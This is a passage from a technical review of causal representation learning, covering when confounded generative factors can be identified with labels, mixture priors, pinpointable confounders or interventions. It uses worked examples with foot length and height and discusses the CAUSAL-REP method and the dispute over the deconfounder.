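The conditional VAE also used label information, so access to labels alone does not explain the improvement. In another experiment, networks learned to recognise shapes from Shapes3D pictures, half of which had a fixed relation between shape and colour. On test pictures without this relation, cdVAE's accuracy was 79.2 percent with no group labels, 84.5 percent with partial labels and 88.2 percent with full labels. Its interventional robustness scores were 0.82, 0.87 and 0.89 respectively.

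These results support the use of labels, but they provide little evidence about common causes. The groups were combinations of object colour and wall colour on CANDLE, and people with and without glasses on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. These are all visible properties of the picture, so they are generative factors rather than causes of the factors. Higher accuracy also does not show that a model has recovered the true factors.

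### Why full knowledge of the confounder is not enough

The claim about the third case fails in the two-factor example. Given C = c, the factors are independent normal variables with mean c and variance 1, so their covariance matrix is the identity matrix for every c. Rotating the factors leaves this matrix unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

Z1 = (G1 + G2)/√2, with mean √2·c, and Z2 = (G2 − G1)/√2, with mean 0.

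Overall size and proportion are independent within every group, so they satisfy Liu and colleagues' criterion exactly, even if C is known without error. A VAE tends to learn them without any labels, but they are not the true factors, because lengthening someone's feet changes both. Liu and colleagues' theorem shows that latent variables that are independent and normal within each group satisfy the criterion, but not that they must be the true factors.

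Conditioning on C changes which mixtures are acceptable. The variables a1·G1 + a2·G2 and b1·G1 + b2·G2 are independent given C if a1·b1 + a2·b2 = 0. The true factors, G1 and G2, are now acceptable, although they are correlated in the whole collection. The pair G1 and G2 − 0.5·G1 is no longer acceptable, because its covariance within each group is −0.5. The sum and difference of G1 and G2 are acceptable with or without conditioning on C.

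With a third factor, G3 = C + N3, nonlinear mixtures can also be independent within every group. C affects only the sum of the three factors. In the two directions at right angles to the sum, the data form the same round cloud in every group. A swirl like the one in the previous section can therefore mix these two directions without breaking the independence.

The printer's catalogue shows a similar problem for factors with only a few values. Suppose a label gives the resin of each object. All soft resin objects are red rings, while the hard resin ones are red or blue cubes. A latent variable could be 1 for red cubes and 0 for blue cubes and red rings. It mixes colour with shape, yet it is independent of shape within each resin, because each resin has only one shape.

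Conditioning may still help a trained VAE by changing which solution it tends to learn. In the two-pixel picture where height counts three times as strongly as foot length, the principal components mix the factors. Within a group, however, the pixels are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 9, so the principal components are the factors themselves. A VAE with a suitable prior for each group would then tend to learn the true factors. This depends on each factor having its own pixel and on the two factors affecting their pixels with different strengths.

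### Groups with different variances

Labels provide more information if the groups differ in how much each factor varies. Suppose there are two groups, and within each the factors are independent. In group A, G1 has variance 1 and G2 has variance 4, while in group B the variances are reversed. The covariance matrices are diag(1, 4) and diag(4, 1), and the means can be anything. For the two linear mixtures above to be uncorrelated in both groups, we need

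a1·b1 + 4·a2·b2 = 0 and 4·a1·b1 + a2·b2 = 0.

Subtracting four times the first equation from the second gives −15·a2·b2 = 0, so a2·b2 = 0, and then a1·b1 = 0 too. Each factor can therefore appear in only one latent variable. The two latent variables together must contain both factors, so each is a rescaled copy of one factor.

In the 45-degree rotation example, the two latent variables have a correlation of 0.6 in group A and −0.6 in group B. If the groups are equally large and have the same means, these correlations cancel when the groups are pooled, and only the group labels reveal the mixing.

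The factors' variances have to change by different proportions between the groups. If the second group had variances 2 and 8 instead, both equations would impose the same condition, and mixtures such as 2·G1 + G2 and 2·G1 − G2 would satisfy both. A confounder that doubles every factor's variance therefore adds no new condition. An experimenter could also produce suitable groups by intervening on the factors.

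### The theorem of identifiable VAEs

Khemakhem and colleagues extend this argument to nonlinear mixing. In their model, called an identifiable VAE or iVAE, the prior for the latent variables depends on u, but the decoder is the same for every value of u. They assume that the log density of each factor G_i in group u is a fixed function of G_i, plus a constant for the group, plus k terms of the form

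T_ij(G_i)·λ_ij(u), for j = 1, …, k.

The functions T describe which features of the distribution can change, and the parameters λ describe how much they change. For a normal factor G with mean μ and variance σ², the two terms are G·μ/σ² and −G²/(2σ²). If both the mean and the variance change between groups, k is 2. If the mean is always 0 and only the variance changes, k is 1 and T is G².

For n factors, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u. Two normal factors need three groups if only their variances change and five if their means change too. Ten normal factors whose means and variances both change need 21. One group serves as a reference, and the differences between its nk parameters and those of each other group form a column of a square matrix L. This matrix must be invertible, which means the groups must differ in nk linearly independent ways. The decoder must also map different latent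 values to different noise-free pictures, and the theorem places technical conditions on the noise and on T.

The proof compares the true factors G with the latent variables Z of any other model of this kind that fits the data perfectly in every group. If we ignore noise, the proof has three main steps.

1. The log density of a picture must be the same whether one calculates it from G or from Z. Each calculation includes a term for how much the decoder stretches space near that picture.
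2. This term is unknown, but it does not depend on the group. Subtracting the equation for the reference group from the others removes it.
3. There remain nk linear equations for the values T(G). If L is invertible, their solution is T(G) = A·T(Z) + constant, where A is a matrix.

The theorem thus reduces an unknown nonlinear mixture to an unknown matrix. If the factors are normal and only their variances change, the matrix cannot mix them either. In that case, the theorem gives G1² = a·Z1² + b·Z2² + constant. The left side is never negative, and it is zero along a curve, wherever G1 = 0. If a and b were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum at only one point. If either were negative, the right side would be negative somewhere. So a or b must be zero, and G1 depends on only one latent variable.

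This argument fails if only the means change, because T(G) is then G itself and the result is only G = A·Z + constant. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that no further argument can rule out the rotations for normal factors with fixed variances. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) stress in *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* that recovery up to such a matrix guarantees only that the representation retains the information about the factors, since each latent variable may still mix several of them.

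The two-factor example does not meet the conditions for even this weaker result. C moves both means by the same amount, so every column of L is a multiple of (1, 1), and L is not invertible. Having more than three values of C doesn't help. *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (2025) describes a related condition as usually satisfied unless the changes are very small, but here the changes can be arbitrarily large and still all point in the same direction.

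A single confounder can meet the condition if it affects the factors differently. Khemakhem and colleagues describe two normal factors with mean 0 and variances u and u². When u is 1, 2 and 3, the variance pairs are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which are enough to identify the factors up to order and a separate transformation of each.

A recorded confounder can make recovery easier because the proof uses differences between groups, which would all be zero if the label were unrelated to the factors. Confounded factors may be identifiable when the confounder is recorded, whereas independent factors with no informative label are unidentifiable, by Locatello and colleagues' theorem. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery, lists two requirements: an observed auxiliary variable and restrictions on how it changes the latent variables. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) builds on the same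 idea and examines when the recovered structure extends to values of the auxiliary variable absent from the training data.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested their model on artificial time series with 40 segments of 1,000 points each. The segment number served as u, and a neural network mixed five factors into five observed variables. The iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. The researchers drew each factor's parameters at random for each segment, which makes L almost certain to be invertible. A real confounder such as age is harder to handle because it moves many bodily measurements in the same direction.

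The theorem also does not fully carry over to a trained model, because the guarantee for training assumes unlimited data, the best possible solution, and an encoder that can represent the true distribution of the latent variables given the picture. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed in the published paper that the theorem holds for discrete observations, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim.

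Some versions of the model do not let the variances differ. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes the iVAE as having a normal prior with a different mean for each group but a variance of 1 for every latent variable. cdVAE has the same design. Both are therefore exceptions for which the theorem cannot rule out rotations.

### Conditioning on the factors

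Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, condition on the factors themselves, using labels. They first show that a method that requires independence across the whole dataset fails even with labels. When categorical factors are correlated, making Z1 and Z2 independent makes at least one of them lose information about its own factor, which is also the reason behind Träuble and colleagues' proposition.

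They propose to minimise the conditional mutual information instead, until

I(Z1; Z2 | G1) = 0 and I(Z1; Z2 | G2) = 0.

Z1 can then contain some information about height, because foot length does, but it must not contain any more information about Z2 once we know the height. Without noise, these conditions rule out smooth mixtures. Among people with the same foot length, both latent variables are functions of height alone, and two smooth functions of the same quantity can be independent only if one of them is constant. The table compares three possible representations in the two-factor example.

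| Latent variables | Independent overall | Independent given C | Independent given G1 | Independent given G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 and G2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G1 + G2 and G1 − G2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| G1 and G2 − 0.5·G1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Conditioning on each factor in turn rules out the rotation that conditioning on C allows. Funke and colleagues assume that the factors have a common cause, but their conditions would also work if one factor caused the other, because the conditions require only that each latent variable depend on its own factor. This approach needs labels for the factors instead of the confounder.

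They calculated the effect for two normal factors with a correlation of 0.8, each measured with some noise. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results match 0.1, a tenth of each factor's variance. The table shows how much of the factors' variance each of three regressions explains.

| Training objective | Test data with correlation 0.8 | Test data without correlation |
|---|---|---|
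| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also independent overall | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Also independent given each factor | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without an independence requirement, the regression estimates each factor as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other measurement. The second term reduces the error from noise while the factors are correlated, but makes the estimates worse once the correlation disappears. Requiring overall independence gives worse results in both situations, even though the regression learns from the true factor values. Requiring conditional independence lowers performance by one percentage point on the correlated data, but performance then holds when the correlation disappears.

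For images, the encoder has a separate group of latent variables for each labelled property. To check independence given a property, the method takes images that share the same value of that property and swaps the other groups of latent variables between them. A second network tries to distinguish the swapped combinations from the original ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Funke and colleagues used ordinary encoders rather than VAEs because the VAE objective would push all the latent variables towards overall independence.

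Funke and colleagues trained classifiers on celebrity photographs selected so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. When the correlation between gender and smiling was 0.8, the ordinary classifier failed on 49 percent of the rare photographs of unsmiling men, while the classifier trained to satisfy conditional independence failed on 25 percent. Requiring overall independence seemed to work on test data with the opposite correlation, but gave poor results on new data with the same correlation as in training. The conditional method still performed better when the researchers removed some of the labels.

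The method handles only categorical properties, and the user has to know in advance which correlations a model should not rely on. That may be clear when a decision must not depend on someone's sex, but is less clear when the correlation is a stable feature of the world.

### When the label is not the common cause

A label may be related to the factors without being their common cause. In the two-factor example, we can calculate the correlation that remains between the true factors within each group. Suppose C is the sum of two independent parts of equal variance, such as an inherited and a nutritional influence on growth, and clothing size is G1 + G2, sometimes with a random error.

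| Label | Correlation between G1 and G2 within groups |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| C | 0 |
| One of the two parts of C | 0.33 |
| Whether C is above or below average | 0.27 |
| Clothing size without error | −1 |
| Clothing size with error variance 1 | −0.40 |
| Clothing size with error variance 3 | 0 |
| C and clothing size with error variance 1 | −0.50 |

When C is only partly known, the true factors still violate the requirement of independence within groups, though less strongly. If the label contains one of C's two parts, the penalty for separating the factors falls from 0.144 to 0.059 nats per person. This agrees with the intermediate accuracy that Liu and colleagues found for partial labels. But the best independent pair is still a mixture, so the looser requirement does not make the true factors a perfect solution. The same applies to a continuous confounder divided into categories,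 as cdVAE requires.

Clothing size, like the picture itself, is a common effect of the factors. Conditioning on it lowers their correlation, turning it from positive to negative if the error is small. Even when C is known, adding clothing size to the labels makes the factors dependent again. Liu and colleagues exclude such labels from their formula.

However, an effect of the factors is not always a bad label. If the error variance is 3, the factors are independent given clothing size, and clothing size divided by 3 has the same joint distribution with the factors as C has. A model trained on the pictures and labels could not distinguish the two, so it would learn equally well, or equally badly, from either. An error variance of exactly 3 would be an unlikely coincidence, but the example shows that, for learning a representation, the label's causal role matters only because it usually determines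 whether the factors are independent within the groups.

Liu and colleagues also say that extra labels are harmless as long as they are not effects of the factors. This is wrong if a label is a common effect of two separate causes, each of which influences a different factor. Suppose a customer's age influences the shape they order from the printer, the season influences the colour, and age and season are unrelated. Shape and colour are then independent. The shop gives and records a discount for all young customers and all winter orders. A discounted order that did not come from a young customer must have come in winter. Among discounted orders, shape therefore provides information about age, and hence about season and colour. Conditioning on the discount makes shape and colour correlated, even though neither affects the discount.

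For example, let A, B, N1 and N2 be independent standard normal variables, with G1 = A + N1, G2 = B + N2 and a label equal to A + B. The factors G1 and G2 are uncorrelated overall but have a correlation of −1/3 given the label. The adjustment formula gives G2 a mean of −0.67 after setting G1 to 2, but the correct mean is 0. The proof of Liu and colleagues' formula assumes that observing Z1 and setting it are equivalent given the labels. That assumption fails here because conditioning on the label makes A and B dependent. Adding every available label to the groups can therefore make entanglement worse.

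### Observed factors as auxiliary variables

The same problem arises when some of the factors have labels and the model must find the others. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries*, give the example of a robot arm filmed by a camera. The angle of one joint may be easy to read from the picture, and the movements of the joints before and after that joint may be independent when its angle is fixed. The model can then use the known angle as the auxiliary variable for finding the other factors.

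Unlike an ordinary confounder, this variable affects the picture directly, so the stretching term in Khemakhem and colleagues' proof depends on this variable's value and subtraction no longer removes it. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the function from factors to pictures preserves volume, meaning that it never stretches or compresses space overall. They call this assumption quite strict, and even the two-pixel picture in which height counts three times violates it. Their proof also assumes that the hidden factors form d groups that are independent of each other given the observed factors. It requires 2d values of the observed factors with sufficiently different effects. Under these conditions, each group of hidden factors can be recovered, but not necessarily the individual factors within it.

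The choice of observed factors to condition on depends on the causal graph, which Kim and colleagues assume is known. In one of their examples, an observed factor G4 is a common cause of two hidden factors, G1 and G3, which both cause another observed factor, G2. Conditioning on G4 alone makes G1 and G3 independent, but also conditioning on G2 makes them dependent again. Kim and colleagues' procedure tries every subset of the observed factors, excluding factors that are only common effects. It counts the independent groups of hidden factors for each subset and chooses the subset that gives the most groups with the fewest labels. The number of subsets becomes very large when there are many observed factors.

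They tested the procedure on pictures of a water tank with a ball in it and a hole through which the water flows out. Ball size and water flow had labels, while the height of the water and the hole did not. A strong flow can come from high water or from the hole, so conditioning on the flow makes these two dependent. The procedure selected only ball size, and conditioning on it alone gave a more disentangled representation than conditioning on both labels. The representations were still more entangled than those for pictures of a pendulum, where all the observed factors were suitable for conditioning.

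Funke and colleagues' method avoids this problem. It requires only that the latent variables for the flow be independent of all the others given the flow, so those for water height and the hole can still depend on each other. But it needs labels for all the factors it is supposed to separate, including the two that are hidden here.

Other methods also use labels for the factors but make different assumptions. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) splits the latent variables into one variable for each labelled factor and a residual part for everything else in the pictures. Komanduri and colleagues use labels for causally related factors and let the prior of each factor depend on its causes. They assume a known causal graph with no hidden common causes, so their guarantee does not cover confounded factors unless the confounder is itself one of the labelled variables. If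 nobody has recorded the groups, a mixture prior can sometimes replace the labels, according to the review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025).

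## Inferring an unobserved confounder from the data

Often nobody has recorded the common cause. Foot length and height are correlated in a collection of photographs even without a record of each person's age and sex, so one can try to infer the cause from the pictures. One approach treats the confounder as membership of a hidden group and builds the groups into the prior. The other computes the confounder's value for each picture from many measurements. Neither can do better than a perfect label for C, and in the two-factor example the 45-degree rotation of the factors went undetected even with that label.

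### Hidden groups in the prior

A mixture prior first picks one of J groups at random and then draws the latent variables from that group's normal distribution:

p(z) = λ1·N(z; μ1, Σ1) + … + λJ·N(z; μJ, ΣJ).

Each group has a share λ, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The latent variables can be independent within every group and still be correlated overall, as with a confounder, but only if they share the same groups. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) gives each latent variable its own mixture because it is designed for independent factors. When each variable's groups are unrelated to the others', the latent variables stay independent, and Träuble and colleagues' proposition still applies.

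Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, prove that such a model can be identifiable without any labels, even if the number of groups is unknown. They assume that the noise in the pictures has a known distribution and that there are no more latent variables than pixels. The decoder must be piecewise affine, meaning that the latent space splits into regions and the decoder is a linear function plus a constant in each. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have this form. The decoder must also be "weakly injective", meaning that in some small region of pictures, each picture comes from only one set of latent values, and that pictures that infinitely many latent values could produce are a negligible part of the decoder's range.

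Under these conditions, any two models that fit the data perfectly have the same prior up to an invertible affine map, Z′ = AZ + b. If the decoder is also continuous and always maps different latent values to different pictures, the decoder is also identifiable up to such a map.

1. Near a suitable picture, both models' decoders are affine and invertible.
2. After an affine change of coordinates, the two priors therefore agree in a small region of the latent space.
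3. The density of a normal mixture is an analytic function, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. The priors therefore agree everywhere.

This rules out the swirl and other curved mixtures, which cannot be written as AZ + b. However, the third step requires knowing the density exactly, and a finite sample from a small region contains little information about distant regions. Kivva and colleagues leave open how many pictures a reliable estimate would need.

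The conditions on the decoder are essential, because an unrestricted decoder could turn one normal mixture into any other. Kivva and colleagues also give an example with the decoder |z|, which is not weakly injective. With this decoder, three groups centred on −2, −1 and 3 produce the same data as three groups centred on −2, 1 and 3, but no affine map turns one set of groups into the other.

Kivva and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not come from a piecewise affine process. Even the fitted models often violate the theorem's conditions. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (2026) applies the theorem to patients' records but notes that its decoder has a curved activation function and is not guaranteed to be injective, and that it learns the noise variance from the data.

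### From an affine map to separate factors

An affine map can still mix foot length with height. In the original two-factor example, the theorem doesn't even show that there is a confounder. C is normal, so the factors have a single joint normal distribution, and the mixture needs only one group. With a standard normal prior, the decoder is then identifiable up to a rotation.

*On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) gives a more general reason. If no observed variable directly measures a hidden variable, averaging over the hidden variable removes it from the model without changing the likelihood. C affects the picture only through the factors, so a model with C fits no better than one without C whose factors are correlated. C can be inferred only under a further assumption, such as normal distributions within groups.

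Suppose instead that C is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The factors still have variance 2 and correlation 0.5, but they now form two round clouds centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which a mixture model can find. If someone's foot length and height are both 0.5, the probability that C is 1 is 0.88. The factors are still not identifiable, because the clouds are round and so the scaled sum and difference of the factors are also independent within each group.

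To recover the separate factors, Kivva and colleagues add two requirements. The factors must be independent within each group, and there must be two groups between which every factor's variance changes by a different proportion. The groups in the previous section with variances (1, 4) and (4, 1) meet the second requirement. It then follows from the same equations as before that the matrix A can only reorder and rescale the factors. With the restriction on the decoder, two unlabelled groups are enough for two normal factors, whereas Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem needs at least three labelled groups.

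Recovering several hidden causes separately is harder. If age and sex both affect only foot length and height, merging them into a single cause with more values leaves the data unchanged. Kivva and colleagues therefore require, among other things, that the factors affected by one hidden cause are never a subset of those affected by another. The factors themselves can still be identifiable without this condition.

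A hidden group does not have to be a cause. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) models pictures in which higher-level concepts such as "car" are effects of lower-level ones such as "wheel" and "door". Selecting pictures of cars and of other objects for a dataset could therefore produce clusters that appear to have a common cause. A mixture prior can describe these clusters, but it does not show which variables an intervention would change.

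Kivva and colleagues' experiments mainly test whether a model reaches the same solution each time. In 50 very small simulated models, the true parameters always had the highest likelihood. They also trained a VAE with a mixture prior ten times on the MNIST handwritten digits. The latent variables from different runs had an average correlation of about 0.70 when matched one to one, and 0.91 after the best affine alignment. Agreement between runs doesn't show that any of them found the true factors.

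Other recent theorems replace the mixture with different restrictions:

- *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) requires only that one factor's value not change the mean of another. Factors that meet this condition are still uncorrelated, so it excludes the two-factor example.
- *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, describes a result for hierarchies in which each hidden variable has at least two "pure children", variables that depend on no other hidden variable. C could have foot length and height as its pure children. Each of these would then need two pure measurements of its own, which ordinary pixels seldom provide.
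- *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) reviews work that restricts the function from factors to observations, in some cases without assuming independence or using labels.
- *Long-Term Individual Causal Effect Estimation via Identifiable Latent Representation Learning* (2025) recovers each hidden confounder separately, but needs an observed label with at least 2d + 1 values for d confounders.

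### Computing the confounder from many measurements

The second approach assumes pinpointability, which means that C is a deterministic function of the observation, C = h(X), and that h is known up to an invertible relabelling of C's values. This is plausible when a few causes influence many measurements, because the noise in the measurements averages out.

In the two-factor example, C still has a variance of 1/3 when both factors are known. If there are K factors of the form G_i = C + N_i, with independent noise, the best estimate of C is the sum of the factors divided by K + 1, and the remaining variance is 1/(K + 1). This variance is 0.09 with ten factors and just under 0.01 with a hundred. In a simulated example, Wang and Jordan treat C as pinpointed when its variance is below 0.01, a threshold they call subjective.

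In a disentangled causal process, a picture contains no information about C beyond what the factors contain, so a photograph with 100,000 pixels does not provide 100,000 such measurements. With two factors, the remaining variance of C is at least 1/3 at any resolution. For this part of their work, Wang and Jordan use a different causal graph, in which C affects the pixels directly and the pixels are independent of one another given C.

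This changes what C stands for. Suppose half of the pixels show foot length and the other half show height, and each pixel has its own noise. Even among people with the same value of the original C, the foot-length pixels are correlated, because N1 affects them all. Conditioning on the pair (G1, G2) makes all the pixels independent. A model fitted to the pixels would therefore pinpoint the factors, or some mixture of them, rather than their common cause.

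### CAUSAL-REP

Wang and Jordan use pinpointability in CAUSAL-REP, an algorithm that looks for features of a picture that cause its label. For example, a network may recognise dogs partly by the grass around them. Grass is a spurious feature, since adding it to a picture without a dog would not lead an annotator to label the picture "dog". A good feature should be sufficient, so that adding it turns the label on, and necessary, so that removing it turns the label off. The probability that a feature Z is both for a label Y is at least

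P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z)).

The algorithm estimates this bound from passive data and searches for features that make it large.

1. Fit a factor model, such as a VAE or a probabilistic version of principal component analysis, to the pictures. If little uncertainty remains about each picture's latent values, use their means as the estimate of C.
2. Fit a model that predicts the label from the candidate features and the estimated C together.
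3. Calculate the bound for each feature while holding the others fixed, and average over the values of C with their overall frequencies.
4. Change the features to increase the bounds. One penalty discourages features that C predicts well, because positivity nearly fails for them. Another discourages dependence on many pixels.
5. Train the final classifier on the selected features alone, without C.

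C helps in the second step. Outdoor scenes may contain both grass and dogs, but among pictures with the same estimated C, grass should add little to the prediction of dogs. The first step involves a tradeoff, because a factor model with more latent variables fits the pictures better, but those variables are harder to pinpoint.

The resulting features do not have to correspond to separate generative factors. The algorithm removes features that are unhelpful for a particular label, and a feature that mixes two relevant factors could still score well.

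### Experiments with digits, faces and reviews

Wang and Jordan first trained classifiers to distinguish the digits 3 and 8 in pictures where colour was correlated with the digit, then tested them on pictures where colour and digit were related differently. They estimated C using a VAE with 64 latent variables. As the training correlation rose, the accuracy of an ordinary network fell quickly, while that of CAUSAL-REP stayed close to the theoretical maximum. Once the correlation exceeded 0.5, CAUSAL-REP was more accurate than both the network and a classifier trained on the VAE's latent variables. Changing the number of latent variables made little difference.

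The results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are weaker. Each training and test set contained 5,000 pictures. Wang and Jordan selected them so that the target attribute and a spurious one were strongly positively correlated in training. In the test set, the correlation was about as strong but negative for five pairs of attributes, and close to zero for the other two. The table gives test accuracy for five of the seven pairs.

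| Target and spurious attribute | Correlation in training | Correlation in test | CAUSAL-REP | Ordinary network | Plain VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arched brows, bags under eyes | 0.78 | −0.80 | 0.539 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Black hair, open mouth | 0.79 | −0.80 | 0.594 | 0.566 | 0.505 |
| Moustache, black hair | 0.76 | −0.78 | 0.525 | 0.512 | 0.540 |
| Goatee, male | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.728 | 0.566 | 0.867 |
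| Moustache, male | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.855 |

CAUSAL-REP beat the ordinary network on all seven pairs, but often by less than the reported spread. In the last two rows it beat the network by a large margin, but the plain VAE did even better. Wang and Jordan explain that goatees and moustaches appear only on men in these samples, so positivity fails. A woman with a goatee is missing from the data, like the blue ring from the printer's catalogue. The penalty in step 4 may then remove useful information about the goatee because it is closely tied to sex, whereas the VAE keeps that information. The VAE's lead is uncertain, however, because the reported spreads of its accuracy in these two rows are 0.165 and 0.212. Wang and Jordan say that the VAE wins only when the training correlation approaches 0.9, but it is also slightly ahead for moustaches and black hair.

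Avoiding spurious features can also reduce accuracy when their correlation with the label is the same in the training and test data. On Kindle book reviews, logistic regression classified 85.0 percent of ordinary test reviews correctly, compared with 61.8 percent for CAUSAL-REP. On test reviews from a different distribution, logistic regression classified 46.8 percent correctly and CAUSAL-REP 57.2 percent.

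If a spurious and a relevant feature always occur together, CAUSAL-REP selects neither. When two features depend on different pixels but never differ, they can be independent only conditional on a variable that determines both. Both are then functions of C, so positivity fails for each.

### Why pinpointability conflicts with positivity

The goatees are missing from the sample by chance, but positivity also fails for a reason that collecting more data cannot fix. The argument for this has four premises.

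1. C is a function of the whole observation, C = h(X).
2. C takes at least two values.
3. If h(x) = c, the picture x cannot occur together with any other value of C.
4. Positivity for the whole observation requires every possible picture to remain possible at every value of C.

The first premise implies the third, and the second and third together contradict the fourth. Wang and Jordan accept this and give up the fourth premise. They require positivity only for the part of the picture that the chosen features depend on, such as a few pixels that are far apart. The function h can still use all the pixels.

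This solution works if the features reveal little about C. With a hundred factors of the form C + N_i, someone with C = 1 can have any foot length, so positivity holds for foot length alone. But when C = 1, the average of all hundred factors has a standard deviation of only 0.1 around 1, so an average of −1 would be 20 standard deviations away. With 20 factors, it would still be nine. CAUSAL-REP's positivity penalty does not detect this problem because it checks one feature at a time, and C explains only half of each factor's variance.

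The conflict also affects methods based on factorized support. Wang and Jordan's proof that disentangled factors have factorized support relies on positivity, under which every combination of these factors' values is possible at every value of C, so no combination can determine C. With a finite number of factors, one therefore cannot assume both exact pinpointability and the positivity needed for that proof for the same confounder.

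### The dispute over the deconfounder

Statisticians had already argued about this conflict in connection with the deconfounder, a method for estimating the effects of several observed causes on an outcome. Wang and Blei proposed it in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018; journal version 2019). *Multiple Causes* (2019) gives the example of estimating how various foods affect body fat when nobody has recorded people's lifestyles. The deconfounder fits a factor model to the foods people eat, uses the model to infer a substitute for lifestyle, and adjusts for that substitute. The argument is that a confounder affecting several causes makes them dependent, so a variable that accounts for all the dependence must capture the confounder.

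D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, gives counterexamples. The first kind also arises with body measurements. Let foot length, height and hand length each be C plus independent noise, and let weight be

Y = 2C + M,

where M is standard normal. Lengthening someone's feet does not affect their weight. Given the three measurements, C has mean (G1 + G2 + G3)/4 and variance 1/4, so Y has mean (G1 + G2 + G3)/2 and variance 2. But the data would be exactly the same if C had no direct effect on weight and

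Y = (G1 + G2 + G3)/2 + M′, with M′ of variance 2.

Lengthening the feet by one unit would then add 0.5 to the weight. The factor model for the three measurements is correct in both cases. Adjusting for the estimate of C does not help, because the estimate is the sum of the measurements divided by 4, and a regression cannot separate its effect from theirs.

More measurements do not necessarily solve the problem. D'Amour shows that if each measurement depends less on C as their number grows, the range of possible effects can stay the same relative size. If the measurements determine C more and more precisely, positivity fails.

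D'Amour's second counterexample uses yes-or-no variables and a factor model with a unique solution, so it can't be blamed on the scale of C being undetermined, as the first might be. The data determine how C is related to the causes, but not how it is related to the outcome among cases with the same causes. With 15,000 simulated cases, a weak penalty on the estimate could move it to any point in the range of possible effects. D'Amour proves that, without restrictions on how the outcome depends on the causes and C, the effects are identifiable only if there is no difference between observing the causes and setting them.

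Imai and Jiang raised similar objections in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019). They called the method an important contribution but warned that the restrictions needed for identification could severely limit its use. In a reply to Ogburn and colleagues, also called *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei maintained that the method's foundations were sound. They listed its assumptions and drawbacks, including that no unobserved confounder may affect only one of the causes and that reducing bias increases variance. They also advised against using the method when the causes influence one another.

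Ogburn and colleagues then published *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). Wang and Blei responded with two new assumptions in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020). Ogburn and colleagues agreed that a factor model can control for confounding under these assumptions, but said that they created new problems for the theorems in the original paper. The two sides did not agree on whether those theorems were sound.

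Later papers are more cautious. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) assumes that the hidden confounder varies smoothly across space, and says this makes recovering it more plausible but not guaranteed. *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026) notes that positivity is hard to justify when there are many causes, even if the confounders are observed.

### What carries over to representation learning

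The uncertainty about weight concerns a direct path from C to an outcome. This part of the dispute does not affect a model that only has to recover the factors, because it has no outcome. CAUSAL-REP has an outcome, the label, but Wang and Jordan assume that annotators choose it by looking at the picture alone. C can then affect the label only through the picture, which excludes the first version of the weight example. They need C instead to define what it means to change one feature of a picture while leaving the rest of the process unchanged. If the label came from elsewhere, such as a blood test on the person in the photograph, C could influence it directly, and D'Amour's objection would apply.

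The objection that many variables can serve as substitutes does apply here. In the two-factor example, conditioning on foot length itself makes the factors independent, because foot length is constant among people with equally long feet and so cannot be correlated with height. Conditioning on clothing size with an error variance of 3 also makes them independent, although clothing size is an effect of the factors. A variable that accounts for the correlation is therefore not necessarily the common cause.

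Wang and Blei's deconfounder starts from separately measured causes, such as the amounts of different foods in a diet, but in representation learning, a model trained on photographs must first learn to separate foot length and height. If it learns their sum and difference instead, a factor model fitted to them would find no confounder, because the sum and difference are independent in the original two-factor example.

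## Interventions, paired observations and changing environments

In the two-factor example, even a perfect label for C is not enough to distinguish the true factors from their sum and difference, but an experiment can do so without observing C. Suppose a studio makes computer-generated photographs of people and, in one batch, sets foot length to G1 = 2 for everyone.

We first assume that the pictures are linear functions of the factors, so any linear readout of a picture has the form a1·G1 + a2·G2. In this batch, the readout equals 2·a1 + a2·G2. Height (G2) still has variance 2, so the readout has variance 2·a2², which is zero only if a2 = 0. A linear readout is therefore constant in the batch only if it is a multiple of G1. A learner who knows that someone fixed one factor, but not which factor or at what value, can search for a constant readout and will find foot length. C affects only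 how height varies, and the argument requires only that it varies.

Selecting existing photographs in which foot length is constant (G1 = 2) would work just as well. Height would be distributed differently in this batch, but it would still vary, and so would any readout that includes it. Separating the factors therefore does not depend on how foot length became constant, although causal questions do. Neither batch determines whether the second latent variable is G2 or G2 − 0.5·G1. Resolving this requires another batch, in which height (G2) is constant.

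### Shifting a factor instead of fixing it

Many interventions change a factor without removing its dependence on C. Suppose the studio adds 3 to everyone's foot length, so that G1 = C + N1 + 3. The variances and the correlation stay the same, and no readout is constant.

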